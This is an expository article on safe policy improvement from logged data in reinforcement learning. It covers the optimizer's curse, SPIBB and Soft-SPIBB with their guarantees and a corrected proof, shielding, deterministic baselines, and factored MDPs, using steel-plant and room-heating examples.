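# Safe policy improvement from logged data in factored environments

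## What is safe policy improvement, and why is learning from logged data risky?

Safe policy improvement is a problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions under uncertainty. An organisation uses a decision rule and has recorded what the rule did and what followed. The task is to compute a better rule from those records, with a guarantee that the new rule will very probably not perform much worse than the old one. Because the method cannot gather more records, the problem belongs to offline (or batch) reinforcement learning.

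A steel plant, for example, melts scrap in batches and moves each batch in a ladle through several treatment stations to the caster. Some batches must reach the caster in an unbroken sequence, and the time each station takes varies, so it matters when each ladle is launched. *Safe Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Simão, 2023) describes a simulation of such a plant in which a simple rule launches ladles according to the time since the last launch. Suppose a real plant had used that rule for ten years, and an engineer now proposed one that also considers where every ladle is. The new rule might save energy and reduce idle time, or it might hold up the caster, and testing it on the running plant would put production at risk.

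Managers in this position usually refuse to adopt a new rule unless they have some assurance about how it compares with the current one, as Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016) observe of companies and hospitals in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*. Trials can also be slow in some fields. In crop management and clinical tests, the outcome of a treatment may take years to appear, and a bad change could stay in force all that time, according to Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019) in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*.

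### The decision problem and its vocabulary

The standard model for such a problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step the process is in a state s, which for the plant might list the position of every ladle. The decision-maker takes an action a, such as launching a ladle or waiting, and receives a reward R(s, a), a number that measures how good the immediate result is. The process then moves to a next state s′ with transition probability P(s′ | s, a). "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the process got there.

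A policy π is a decision rule. It gives, for every state, the probability π(a | s) of taking each action. To compare policies one needs a single score, and the usual one is the value V(π), the expected sum of rewards when π makes all the decisions, with later rewards counting for less:

V(π) = E[ R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + … ]

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. If no reward exceeds Rmax in size, no value can exceed Rmax(1 + γ + γ² + …) = Rmax/(1−γ) in size. Vmax is a known upper limit on the size of values. With γ = 0.95, Vmax is at most 20 times Rmax, and 1/(1−γ) = 20 is roughly the number of steps over which the policy's consequences matter.

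The baseline policy, written πb, is the rule already in use (many papers call it the behaviour policy). The logged dataset is the fixed set of states, actions, rewards and next states that the baseline produced. It usually consists of trajectories, which are recorded runs from start to end. A state-action pair is a state together with one action that could be taken in it.

The true transition probabilities are unknown, but we can estimate them from the dataset. If the plant took action a in state s forty times and state s′ followed ten of those times, the estimate of P(s′ | s, a) is 10/40. Doing this for every state-action pair and next state gives the estimated model. The obvious approach is then to find the policy with the highest value in this model and use it. Laroche and colleagues note that several well-known offline algorithms, despite their apparent differences, all arrive at this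 policy when the number of states is finite.

### Why the best-looking policy disappoints

Suppose that in one state the plant can choose among eleven delays before the next launch, and the reward is 1 if the batch reaches the caster on time and 0 otherwise. The usual delay works 70% of the time, and each of the other ten works 40%. The baseline nearly always picks the usual delay, so 980 of 1,000 records are for that delay and only two are for each alternative.

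The estimate for the usual delay will be close to 0.70. The estimate for an alternative with two records can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, and it is 1 with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The chance that at least one of the ten alternatives has an estimate of 1 is 1 − 0.84¹⁰, or about 83%. When this happens, the estimated model ranks a bad delay above the good one, and the plant's on-time rate in this state drops from about 69% to 40%.

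Each of the eleven estimates is right on average, but choosing the highest introduces error because that estimate is disproportionately likely to be inflated by luck. Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse. It shrinks as records accumulate. With twenty tries of each alternative instead of two, the chance that any of the ten reaches 70% is about 6%.

However, more records of the good action do not help. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020) gives an extreme example with 1,000 actions. The first succeeds 99% of the time and has 10,000 records. Each of the others succeeds 1% of the time and has a single record. The first action's observed success rate is almost certainly slightly below 100%, since 10,000 tries will include some failures. At least one of the other 999 will almost certainly have succeeded on its only try,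 giving it an observed success rate of exactly 100%. Choosing the action with the highest observed success rate therefore nearly always means choosing one that fails 99% of the time.

A short derivation shows where the loss comes from. Write V̂(π) for the value of a policy in the estimated model, and let π̂ be the policy for which V̂ is highest. Then V̂(π̂) ≥ V̂(πb), and it follows that

V(πb) − V(π̂) ≤ [V(πb) − V̂(πb)] + [V̂(π̂) − V(π̂)]

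The first bracket is the amount by which the estimated model undervalues the baseline. It is usually small, because the baseline generated the data. The second is the amount by which the model overvalues the chosen policy, and it isn't reliably small. Any policy might be chosen, so a guarantee made in advance has to cover the largest overestimate among all of them. Buckman and colleagues prove a general version of this inequality and point out that one good policy with an accurate estimate is enough to keep the first kind of error harmless, but a single large overestimate of any policy can lead to choosing a bad one.

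With many states the number of candidates becomes enormous. A problem with 25 states and 4 actions has 4²⁵ policies that pick one fixed action per state, about 10¹⁵. Errors also spread from state to state. The value of taking action a in state s is

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

where the sum runs over next states s′, so an inflated value in one state raises the apparent value of every action that leads there. The optimised policy will steer towards the very part of the process about which the records contain least.

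Laroche and colleagues measured the effect on a grid of this size. An agent has to cross from one corner to the opposite one, and each move goes in the intended direction only 75% of the time. For each dataset size, they generated 100,000 datasets from a baseline that took some actions very rarely. Optimising the estimated model beat the baseline on average, but it produced disastrous policies fairly often, at times even from very large datasets. This happened because some state-action pairs still appeared only once or twice, and when a pair appears only once, the estimated model gives the recorded outcome a probability of 1.

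The risk depends heavily on how the data was collected. When the same researchers collected data with a policy that chose actions uniformly at random, the naive method became safe once it had at least 100 trajectories. The danger is therefore greatest with data from a settled rule that seldom does anything unusual, which is the kind organisations tend to have.

The theoretical guarantee for the naive method is also weak. Petrik and colleagues prove that its policy falls short of the best possible one by at most 2γRmax/(1−γ)² times the largest error in any estimated transition distribution, where the error is the sum of the absolute differences over next states. This error can be as high as 2, and we have to assume that value for any state-action pair with no records. With γ = 0.95, a single such pair therefore raises the bound to 1,520 times Rmax, which is uninformative because the values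 of any two policies can differ by at most 40 times Rmax.

### The safe policy improvement criterion

The average result over many datasets is of little use to a plant that has one dataset and will make one change. The criterion therefore limits the probability of a bad outcome. A method satisfies it if, with probability at least 1−δ, the value of the policy it returns is at least the baseline's value minus ζ:

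Pr( V(π) ≥ V(πb) − ζ ) ≥ 1 − δ

Both values refer to the true process, not the estimated model. The number ζ (zeta) is the largest loss of value that the guarantee allows, and δ (delta) is the allowed probability that the guarantee fails. If the plant faced the launch decision above repeatedly with γ = 0.95, the baseline's value would be about 13.9. A guarantee with ζ = 0.5 and δ = 0.05 would then mean 95% confidence that the on-time rate falls by no more than 2.5 percentage points.

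A guarantee is informative only if ζ is small relative to 2Vmax. Values lie between −Vmax and Vmax, so every policy meets the criterion once ζ reaches 2Vmax.

The definition varies somewhat between papers. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, let the user set a minimum performance level and require that the method return a policy below it with probability at most δ. Setting that level to the baseline's value minus ζ gives the criterion above. Petrik and colleagues call a policy safe only if it is at least as good as the baseline, which corresponds to ζ = 0. However, they use ζ to mean the gain over the baseline that a policy can guarantee, so comparing their formulas with later ones requires care.

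The probability is also easy to misread. Thomas and colleagues stress that calling a policy safe is a statement about what the data justify believing, not about the policy itself, which either is or is not worse than the baseline once it exists. They also state the assumption that the process still behaves as it did when the data were logged. If the plant has since replaced its furnace, the stated δ is only approximate.

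As Simão points out, returning the baseline unchanged always satisfies the criterion, for any ζ ≥ 0 and any amount of data. Safety is therefore not enough, and a method should also find the highest-value policy it can among those that satisfy the criterion. Methods differ in how much improvement they can justify from a given number of records. SPIBB, the tabular method of Laroche and colleagues, keeps to the baseline wherever there are too few records, which may be almost everywhere when there is little data.

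"Safe" has several other meanings in reinforcement learning, and the criterion implies none of them. One is avoiding hazardous states. If the plant's reward depends only on on-time batches, a new policy could raise the value by sending ladles past the crew at closer intervals and still satisfy the criterion. Methods for avoiding hazards typically add a separate cost signal and cap it, or rule out certain states. Simão gives the example of a self-driving car that is rewarded for short travel time and might learn to speed. Constraining the danger directly is more practical than relying on a single reward to balance travel time against safety.

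Another meaning of "safe" concerns the spread of outcomes. Value is an expectation, so it ignores variance. For example, an old rule might produce exactly 10 batches every shift, while a new one produces 21 in half of all shifts and none in the rest. The new rule averages 10.5, so it counts as a safe improvement even though half the shifts produce nothing. A plant that could not survive an empty shift would need a risk-averse criterion, one that penalises variance or is based on the worst outcomes. Safe policy improvement instead addresses uncertainty about the process itself, which more data would reduce.

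### How the number of states grows

The obvious remedy is to wait until every state-action pair has enough records. Whether this is feasible depends on the number of pairs. In practice, a state is usually a list of facts, such as whether each station is free, whether the next ladle is full, and whether the caster is running. Each yes-or-no variable doubles the number of states, so n variables give 2ⁿ states. Ten variables give 1,024 states, twenty give about a million, and thirty give about a billion.

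If the plant's state consists of twenty such variables and there are four possible actions, there are roughly 4.2 million state-action pairs. A plant that recorded one decision every minute for ten years would have about 5.3 million records. Even if these were spread evenly, each pair would have little more than one record, which is fewer than the two per alternative that caused the trouble with the launch delays. With thirty variables, there would be one record for about every 800 pairs.

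Real records are very unevenly spread. This helps a little, since many combinations never occur and need no estimate. But the baseline determines which ones do occur, and in the steel-plant study Simão reports, even small departures from the old rule could lead to states for which that rule had never been defined. A baseline that always takes the same action in a given state is even worse, because with four actions it leaves at least three quarters of all state-action pairs unrecorded, however long the plant keeps logging.

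A tabular method estimates each state-action pair only from that pair's own samples. If the plant has launched a ladle a thousand times in one state but never in another that differs only in whether one distant station was free, the method cannot use those thousand samples to estimate the effect of launching a ladle in the second state.

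## How do tabular methods limit the risk of changing a policy?

Tabular methods limit the risk by restricting how much a new policy can depend on actions with few records, since they cannot supply the missing data. The four main approaches are to test a finished policy on held-out data, plan for the worst process consistent with the data, penalise actions with few records, and forbid changes where records are scarce. SPIBB takes the last approach, and a lot of later work builds on SPIBB.

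### Testing a candidate on held-out records

High-confidence policy improvement, the method of Thomas and colleagues, does not need a model of the process. In the version that Laroche and colleagues implemented, it splits the logged dataset in two. An ordinary learning algorithm computes a policy from one part, and the method mixes that policy with the baseline in eleven proportions, ranging from all new policy to all baseline. It then uses the other part to compute a lower bound on the value of each mixture and returns the mixture with the highest bound.

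The held-out trajectories came from the baseline, so their average reward measures the baseline and not the candidate. Importance sampling corrects for this by multiplying each trajectory's total reward by a weight, the product over its steps of

π(a | s) / πb(a | s)

Trajectories that the candidate policy would produce more often than the baseline get more weight. The weighted average is unbiased for any process, even one with infinitely many states.

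These methods can produce estimates with high variance. Suppose the candidate policy always takes one particular action in each state, and the baseline takes that action half the time. Over ten steps, only one trajectory in 1,024 agrees with the candidate throughout, on average. It gets a weight of 1,024, and all the others get zero. Over twenty steps, only about one in a million agrees. Laroche and colleagues cite a proof that the amount of data such methods need grows exponentially with the number of steps.

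Thomas and colleagues proposed three versions of the lower bound. Laroche and colleagues found one too conservative and another too slow, so they used the third, a Student's t-test, which assumes that the average return follows a normal distribution. On their grid problem, they got the best compromise between safety and improvement by setting the allowed failure probability to 0.9, which means a confidence of only 10%.

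### Planning for the worst plausible model

Petrik and colleagues start from the estimated model and an error e(s, a) for each state-action pair. They count a model as plausible if, for every pair, its transition distribution is within e(s, a) of the estimated one. If the errors come from a suitable statistical bound, the true process is among the plausible models with probability at least 1−δ.

The standard robust method finds the policy with the highest worst-case value over all plausible models. It adopts this policy only if that value exceeds the best value the baseline could have. Petrik and colleagues show with a small example why this test is too strict. The process passes through a state with an unknown outcome, worth either −10 or +10. In an earlier, well-understood state, a better action would gain 1. The improved policy is therefore worth −9 or 11, and the baseline −10 or 10. The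 test rejects the improved policy because its worst value, −9, is below the baseline's best value, 10, although the improved policy is better by exactly 1 in both cases. If the uncertainty is large enough, the baseline also fails when it is tested against itself.

Their alternative, robust baseline regret, compares the two policies under the same model each time. It looks for the policy π that maximises

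min over plausible M of [ V_M(π) − V_M(πb) ]

where V_M is the value in model M. The baseline scores zero, so the solution scores at least zero, and with probability 1−δ it is no worse than the baseline in the true process. The best solution may have to randomise. If one change gains 1 in the first of two plausible models and nothing in the second, and another change does the reverse, neither guarantees any gain, but choosing between them with equal probability guarantees ½.

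Petrik and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every instance in a reasonable time. They propose a tractable approximation that treats the transitions under the baseline's actions as exactly known. This is reasonable when the baseline always takes the same action in a state and has taken it many times. In their simulation of a battery owner buying and selling energy, the approximation gave the largest improvement in most cases, although each result is an average of only five runs.

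Laroche and colleagues object that if the baseline has some chance of taking every action, the approximation treats every estimate as exact and becomes the naive method. The standard robust method didn't do well in their tests either. On the grid, it returned the baseline unchanged for every dataset of fewer than 50,000 trajectories. When they switched off the final test, the policies it proposed kept the agent in the middle of the grid, where records were plentiful, instead of moving it toward the goal.

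### Penalising rarely tried actions

A simpler approach is to lower the estimated reward of each pair according to how few records it has, and then optimise as usual. In the reward-adjusted method, which Petrik and colleagues introduced and Laroche and colleagues simplified, the adjusted reward is

R̂(s, a) − κ/√N(s, a)

where R̂ is the average recorded reward, N(s, a) is the number of records and κ sets the strength of the penalty. A penalty in one place also discourages actions that lead there.

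The results depend heavily on κ. On the grid, where the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal, the theory gave a κ of about 100, a penalty so large that no policy would approach the goal. Laroche and colleagues found that κ = 0.003 worked very well on average, but at 0.002 the method behaved like the naive one, and at 0.004 its policies avoided the goal. Even at 0.003, it produced some disastrous policies from small datasets. An organisation with a single dataset and no simulator has no obvious way to find such a narrow range.

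*Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues, 2022) describes two other penalties. R-MIN assigns the lowest possible value to every state-action pair with too few records. DUIPI estimates the variance of each action's value, carrying the uncertainty from state to state, and subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from the value. The original DUIPI could still choose actions with no records at all, so Scholl and colleagues had to add a rule to prevent this. In their tests, the best κ for the reward-adjusted method was 0.05 on one benchmark and 2 on the other.

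### How SPIBB works

SPIBB leaves the estimated rewards alone and restricts the policy instead. It needs the logged dataset, the baseline's action probabilities and a threshold m, and proceeds as follows:

1. Count the records N(s, a) of every state-action pair and compute the estimated model.
2. Mark each pair with fewer than m records as bootstrapped.
3. In each state, give every bootstrapped action exactly the probability the baseline gives it.
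4. Give all the remaining probability to the well-sampled action with the highest estimated value.
5. Recompute the action values under the new policy and repeat step 4 until the policy stops changing.

Laroche and colleagues call this strict version Πb-SPIBB. They also propose a relaxed version, Π≤b-SPIBB, in which the baseline's probability is only an upper limit for a bootstrapped action. It goes through the actions from highest to lowest estimated value, giving each bootstrapped action its baseline probability until it reaches a well-sampled action, which gets all the remaining probability.

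This example uses action values and baseline probabilities from Laroche and colleagues. Suppose m is 20 and the four actions have 5, 26, 21 and 12 records, so actions 1 and 4 are bootstrapped.

| Action | Records | Estimated value | Baseline | Naive method | Strict SPIBB | Relaxed SPIBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 26 | 2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 21 | 3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
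| 4 | 12 | 4 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Strict SPIBB moves the baseline's 0.4 probability for action 2 to action 3. Relaxed SPIBB also moves the 0.1 probability for action 1 to action 3. The estimated values in this state are 2.6 for the baseline, 3.0 for strict SPIBB, 3.2 for relaxed SPIBB and 4.0 for the naive choice.

Suppose action 4 did well by chance in its twelve records and is really worth 1. The naive choice is then worth 1.0, below the baseline's true 2.0. Strict SPIBB is worth 2.4, still 0.4 more than the baseline. This advantage doesn't depend on the true values of actions 1 and 4, because strict SPIBB takes both exactly as often as the baseline does.

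The relaxed version lacks this protection. If action 1 is really worth 10 but its five records understate that by chance, the baseline is worth 3.5 and the relaxed SPIBB policy only 3.2, because relaxed SPIBB dropped a good action on weak evidence. Laroche and colleagues prove a safety guarantee only for the strict version.

### The threshold and the guarantee

The threshold comes from a standard bound on how far observed frequencies can stray from true probabilities. Let ε be the largest error that is acceptable in an estimated transition distribution, summed over next states. With m records of a pair, the probability of a larger error is at most

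2^|S| · exp(−mε²/2)

where |S| is the number of states. The factor 2^|S| appears because the bound has to cover every possible set of next states. To make all |S||A| pairs accurate together with probability 1−δ, it is enough to keep the failure probability of each below δ/(|S||A|). Solving for m gives

m = (2/ε²) log( |S||A|2^|S| / δ )

This follows from the error bound of Petrik and colleagues. Laroche and colleagues put an extra 2 inside the logarithm in their theorem because they estimate rewards as well as transitions, though they drop it in the last line of the proof. The extra 2 makes little difference to m.

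Their theorem states that, with probability at least 1−δ, the strict SPIBB policy π meets the safe policy improvement criterion with

ζ = 4εVmax/(1−γ) − [ V̂(π) − V̂(πb) ]

The bracketed term is the improvement over the baseline in the estimated model. It is never negative, because the baseline is one of the policies SPIBB can choose.

The proof has to account for bootstrapped pairs, whose estimates may be very inaccurate. Every policy SPIBB may choose takes bootstrapped actions with the same probabilities as the baseline, so the policies differ only in how they choose among well-sampled actions. Laroche and colleagues therefore redefine a decision as taking a well-sampled action and then following the baseline through any bootstrapped actions until the next choice among well-sampled actions. If the baseline generated the data, they contain at least m examples of each such decision and its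 outcome.

In this redefined problem, every decision has an accurate estimate, and the estimated value of any allowed policy is within 2εVmax/(1−γ) of its true value. Comparing the new policy with the baseline involves two such errors, which add up to at most 4εVmax/(1−γ). Laroche and colleagues suspect that this bound can be halved but have not proved it.

With SPIBB, the user chooses the threshold m. State-action pairs that appear fewer than m times in the data can limit how much the policy improves, but they do not invalidate the guarantee as they do for the naive method.

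However, a useful guarantee needs a very large m. For a grid with 25 states and 4 actions, with γ = 0.95 and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is about 25. An error of ε = 0.1 requires about 5,000 records of a pair, and the first term of ζ is still 8Vmax, four times the largest possible difference between two policies. Reducing that term to 2Vmax, where the guarantee starts to become informative, takes about 80,000 records of every pair at which SPIBB is to change the policy. The requirement also grows with the number of states, because 2^|S| is inside the logarithm. Wienhöft and colleagues proved a tighter bound in 2023.

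In practice people use far smaller thresholds. Laroche and colleagues mostly report results for m between 5 and 20. With m = 10 on the same grid, the formula gives ε ≈ 2.2, but two distributions can differ by at most 2. Their experiments are therefore evidence about SPIBB as a rule of thumb, and the theorem gives no useful guarantee for the settings they used.

### The original experiments

Laroche and colleagues ran their main comparison on the 5×5 grid with the rarely exploring baseline. The baseline's value was 0.4, and the best possible policy's was 0.6. They trained a policy with every method on each dataset, and the datasets ranged from 10 to 10,000 trajectories. They reported the average value over all runs and also over the worst 1% of runs, which is a better measure of safety.

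Relaxed SPIBB stayed above the baseline even in the worst 1% of runs. The strict version performed almost as well and was slightly unsafe only with a low threshold and 10 trajectories. High-confidence policy improvement was nearly safe but performed noticeably worse than the best policy. With m = 20, SPIBB was more cautious on small datasets and still came close to the best policy on large ones.

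Surprisingly, the version without a proof did better. Laroche and colleagues explain that a baseline tends to choose actions that are better than average, which gives the relaxed version an advantage. When they collected the data with uniformly random actions, the advantage disappeared and the strict version did slightly better. On this random data, both versions were somewhat unsafe with m ≤ 10 and at most 20 trajectories, which is consistent with the theory, since it assumes that the data came from the baseline.

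They then generated random decision processes with 50 states and 4 actions, with baselines that ranged from nearly random to nearly optimal. When the baseline was poor, almost any change improved it, and the naive and reward-adjusted methods beat SPIBB, which was too cautious on small datasets. When the baseline was nearly optimal, only the SPIBB methods were safe by the researchers' standard, which tolerates a small loss. SPIBB is therefore most useful to organisations whose current rule is already good.

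Laroche and colleagues also tested SPIBB in a simulated helicopter task with continuous positions and speeds, where no state occurs twice. They used a neural network to estimate values and replaced the record counts with a measure of how many recorded states lay nearby. With 10,000 to 30,000 recorded transitions, the standard network method performed worse than the baseline on average. SPIBB improved on the baseline on average with any threshold of at least 1, and in the worst 10% of runs with a threshold of at least 8. The nearness measure pools data across states, which worked here because similar positions and speeds have similar consequences. In the steel plant, two states that differ in a single variable, such as whether the caster is running, may have quite different consequences.

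### Soft-SPIBB and its correction

With a threshold of 20, SPIBB treats an action with 19 records like one with none, and an action with 21 like one with a million. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replace this cut-off with a budget. Each action has an error e(s, a) that shrinks as its records accumulate, in proportion to 1/√N(s, a). In every state the new policy must satisfy

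Σ e(s, a) · |π(a | s) − πb(a | s)| ≤ β

where the sum runs over actions and β is the budget. (The papers write ε for the budget, which is a different quantity from the ε in the threshold above.)

In the four-action example, suppose the well-sampled actions 2 and 3 have an error of 0.5, and actions 1 and 4 have an error of 2. Moving 0.4 of probability from action 2 to action 3 gives an error-weighted change of 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.4. Moving only 0.1 from action 1 to action 4 gives the same total, 0.1 × 2 + 0.1 × 2. Soft-SPIBB can make small changes to the probabilities of uncertain actions if the estimated gain is large enough to justify them. Strict SPIBB is the special case in which bootstrapped actions have infinite error and all others have an error of β/2.

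Nadjahi and colleagues give an exact algorithm, which solves a linear program in each state, and a faster approximate one. The approximate algorithm moves probability from the action with the lowest estimated value to the action with the largest gain per unit of error, until it has used up the budget. They report that Soft-SPIBB beat SPIBB on average performance and safety.

Soft baseline bootstrapping was also claimed to be provably safe, but this was wrong. In the master's thesis *Evaluation of Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, Scholl (2021) found faults in the proofs, and Scholl and colleagues published an extended account the following year.

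The main fault is in an assumption about how uncertainty changes from one step to the next. The guarantee requires the expected error at the next state-action pair to be at most κ times the error at the current one, for some κ below 1/γ. Scholl and colleagues give a simple process where this fails. A starting state has one action, which leads to one of n final states with equal probability. If the dataset contains N visits to the starting state, each final state has about N/n. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of visits, so it is about √n times larger at the next step. For any γ above 0.71, two final states are enough to break the assumption.

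This kind of branching is common. Scholl and colleagues also checked the assumption on the random decision processes that Nadjahi and colleagues had used, and found no combination of baseline and dataset that satisfied it for discount factors above 0.6.

Nadjahi and colleagues had another theorem that did not need this assumption, but it applies only to "advantageous" policies. A policy is advantageous if, in every state, the actions it chooses have at least as high an average value under the baseline as the baseline's own choices. The Soft-SPIBB algorithms do not ensure this when they run for more than one round of improvement. The proof also applied Hoeffding's inequality, which concerns averages of independent quantities, to values computed from the estimated model, and Scholl and colleagues could see no way to justify that step.

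Their correction estimates the value of each action under the baseline directly, as the average total reward that followed it in the data. It also adds the advantage condition as a constraint on the algorithm. The resulting method, Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB, satisfies

V(π) ≥ V(πb) − βGmax/(1−γ)

in every state with probability at least 1−δ, where Gmax is the largest possible total discounted reward in a single run. The argument is fairly short. The difference between the two policies' values is a sum over the states that the new policy visits. In each state, errors in the estimated action values contribute at most βGmax because of the budget, and the rest cannot be negative because of the advantage condition. Summing over discounted steps gives the factor 1/(1−γ).

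For each pair, the theorem requires the total rewards being averaged to be independent of one another. If a trajectory visits the same pair twice, the two totals share most of their rewards, so a careful user would keep only one.

The errors in this theorem don't contain the factor 2^|S|, because they concern a single number for each state-action pair rather than a whole distribution. The guarantee still allows only small changes to the policy. With γ = 0.95, limiting the loss to 0.1Gmax requires a budget of 0.005. If the problem has 25 states and 4 actions, and δ = 0.05, an action with 1,000 records has an error of about 0.13. The budget then allows a shift of only about two percentage points of probability between two such actions.

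In their performance tests, Scholl and colleagues used budgets of 1 and 2 and set δ to 1, which gives no guarantee. The best performer in the SPIBB family was again a version without a safety proof, which counts only increases in an action's probability against the budget. With settings that made the bounds meaningful, the provably safe methods needed huge amounts of data.

### When the baseline is unknown

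All the SPIBB methods copy the baseline's probabilities, so they require those probabilities as input. An automated controller can supply them, but where people made the decisions, as in crop management or pharmaceutical tests, nobody may be able to say how often those people would have chosen each action in each situation.

The obvious remedy is to estimate the baseline from the same data. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019), by Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, studies how SPIBB and Soft-SPIBB behave when this estimate replaces the real baseline. The estimate is the fraction of visits to a state on which the decision-maker took each action:

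π̂b(a | s) = N(s, a)/N(s)

For a state with no visits, one can assume that all actions are equally likely.

A simple decomposition shows how this affects the guarantee. The loss relative to the true baseline is

V(πb) − V(π) = [V(πb) − V(π̂b)] + [V(π̂b) − V(π)]

If SPIBB's guarantee holds relative to the estimated baseline, the second bracket is at most ζ. The first bracket is the extra loss from not knowing the real baseline, so the allowed loss grows by however much worse the estimated baseline might be. The chance that the estimate is far off must also be added to δ.

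The additional loss from estimating the baseline policy is usually modest, because the estimate is most accurate in the states the baseline visits most. If the true probability of an action is 0.7, the typical error is about 0.14 after 10 visits to the state and about 0.014 after 1,000. Large errors occur mainly in states that the baseline rarely reaches, which contribute little to its value. In a thesis chapter, Simão provides formal guarantees relative to the true baseline without direct access to it, and reports that experiments with finite and continuous states support them.

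SPIBB can still rule out a rare emergency action when the baseline policy is estimated from the log. If an operator takes the action on 2% of visits to some state and the log contains 20 visits to that state, there is a 67% chance that the action never appears. The estimated baseline then gives it probability zero, and so will SPIBB.

### Adding a shield against unsafe states

The safe policy improvement criterion does not rule out hazardous states. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) therefore combines SPIBB with a shield, a rule that removes dangerous actions before the optimisation begins. The user must specify which states are unsafe, which are targets, and which transitions are possible. The method estimates the probabilities of those transitions from the logged dataset.

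The shielding method first puts an interval around each estimated transition probability, wide enough that all the intervals contain the true values with high probability. For each state-action pair, it then computes the chance of reaching a target without first entering an unsafe state. This calculation uses the least favourable probabilities within the intervals and assumes that the agent takes the safest available actions afterwards. The shield allows an action only if this chance exceeds 1−θ, where θ is a risk limit the user chooses.

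The shield takes the baseline's probability for forbidden actions and spreads it equally over the allowed ones. It also marks every forbidden state-action pair as bootstrapped, however many records the pair has, so that SPIBB copies the shielded baseline's probability of zero. SPIBB's guarantee therefore compares the new policy with the shielded baseline. If the original baseline earned high rewards by taking risks, the new policy may earn less than the original did.

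Galesloot and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every allowed action leaves at least a 1−θ chance of reaching a target safely if the safest actions follow. This guarantee doesn't count risks already taken, so the shield limits the risk of each decision but not the total risk of a policy. Suppose one action reaches the target for certain, while another has a 10% chance of an accident and otherwise leaves the process where it was. With θ = 0.2, the shield allows both. If the second action earns more reward, the policy may take it every time, and an accident will eventually happen.

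The experiments covered four simulated problems, each repeated 1,000 times, the largest being a version of Pacman with about 118,000 states. With small datasets, adding the shield generally improved average performance, both across all runs and in the worst 1%. In Pacman, the worst 1% of runs with the shield were better than the average run without it, at every dataset size. On a frozen-lake problem, where the agent must cross a grid without falling into a hole, the shielded methods almost never produced a policy with a negative value. With large datasets, the results with and without the shield converged.

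The comparison is somewhat uneven because the shield uses information about unsafe states and possible transitions that ordinary SPIBB lacks. The proof also assumes that at least one action in every state passes the shield, which is doubtful for the small datasets where the benefit was greatest. For a problem with 50 states, 4 actions and 4 possible outcomes per action, 10 records give an interval of about ±0.70 around each probability at the paper's confidence level. Few actions could pass a limit of θ = 0.2 with intervals that wide. When no action passes, the method allows the one that comes closest and any others nearly as good, and the formal guarantee no longer applies.

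### Why a deterministic baseline defeats tabular methods

Many rules used in practice are deterministic, meaning they always take the same action in a given state. The simple launch rule in the steel-plant simulation is also deterministic. Strict SPIBB cannot improve such a rule, however long the plant keeps records.

Suppose a deterministic baseline waits in some state, and the log contains a million visits to that state. None of those records show any other action, so the other actions are bootstrapped, and SPIBB copies their baseline probability, which is zero. Waiting is the only well-sampled action, so it gets the remaining probability of 1. The same happens in every state, so SPIBB returns the baseline. The relaxed version also returns the baseline, because its upper limit for each untried action is zero.

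A little randomness in the baseline would change this. If the plant had launched a ladle on 1% of those visits, the log would contain about 10,000 examples. But an organisation with a strict rule has usually avoided such experiments on purpose.

The other tabular strategies also fail on untried actions, for related reasons. In Soft-SPIBB, an action with no records has infinite error, which exceeds any error budget. The reward-adjusted method divides by the square root of the number of records, which is zero. Importance sampling can reweight only recorded trajectories, and none contains the new action. Under robust baseline regret, every next state is plausible after an untried action, so the worst-case model always leads to the worst state.

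Lowering the threshold doesn't help either. With m = 1, an action with no records is still bootstrapped. With m = 0, SPIBB becomes the naive method, which has to assume a value for the untried action. Laroche and colleagues first tried the highest possible value, which produced very bad policies. They then tried the lowest, which never makes the action preferable to another.

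## How can a factored model predict an action that was never tried in a state?

A factored model predicts each part of the next state separately, so it can combine records of the parts from different states. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping in Factored Environments* (Simão and Spaan, 2019) illustrates this with a controller that regulates the temperatures T₁, T₂ and T₃ of three rooms in a row. The first room shares a wall only with the second, so given the current values of T₁ and T₂, its next temperature does not depend on T₃.

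Suppose each of the three rooms has its own heater and a thermometer with ten levels. There are 1,000 states, but of the three temperatures, only T₁ and T₂ affect the first room's next temperature. They have 100 combinations, so each estimate can use the records of ten states. If the first heater has often run while the third room was cold, but never while the third room was warm, we can still use those records to estimate how fast the first room would heat up in the untried case.

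A complete prediction also needs the next temperatures of the other two rooms. The second room is harder to predict because it borders both of the others, so its next temperature depends on all three current temperatures.

### The factored MDP and its diagram

In a factored Markov decision process (MDP), the state is a list of variables, and each variable's next value depends on only a few of the current values. *Exploiting Structure in Policy Construction* (Boutilier, Dearden and Goldszmidt, 1995) introduced the idea for planning problems, where the probabilities are known but there are too many states to list. It described the process with a temporal Bayesian network, which later papers usually call a dynamic Bayesian network.

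The network is a two-column diagram, with the variables at the current step on the left and the same variables one step later on the right. An arrow from a current variable to a next-step variable means the first directly influences the second. The current variables with arrows into a next-step variable are its parents. Kearns and Koller (1999), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs*, give the example of a robot whose next location may depend on its current position, velocity and orientation, but not on what it is carrying or how much paper is in the printer.

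Each next-step variable also has a table of probabilities, with one row for every setting of its parents. Simão works through a case with three yes-or-no variables, where the next value of the second depends on the current values of the first and second. The second variable's table therefore has four rows, which give one of its two values probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2. Each row covers two of the process's eight states, and those two differ only in the third variable.

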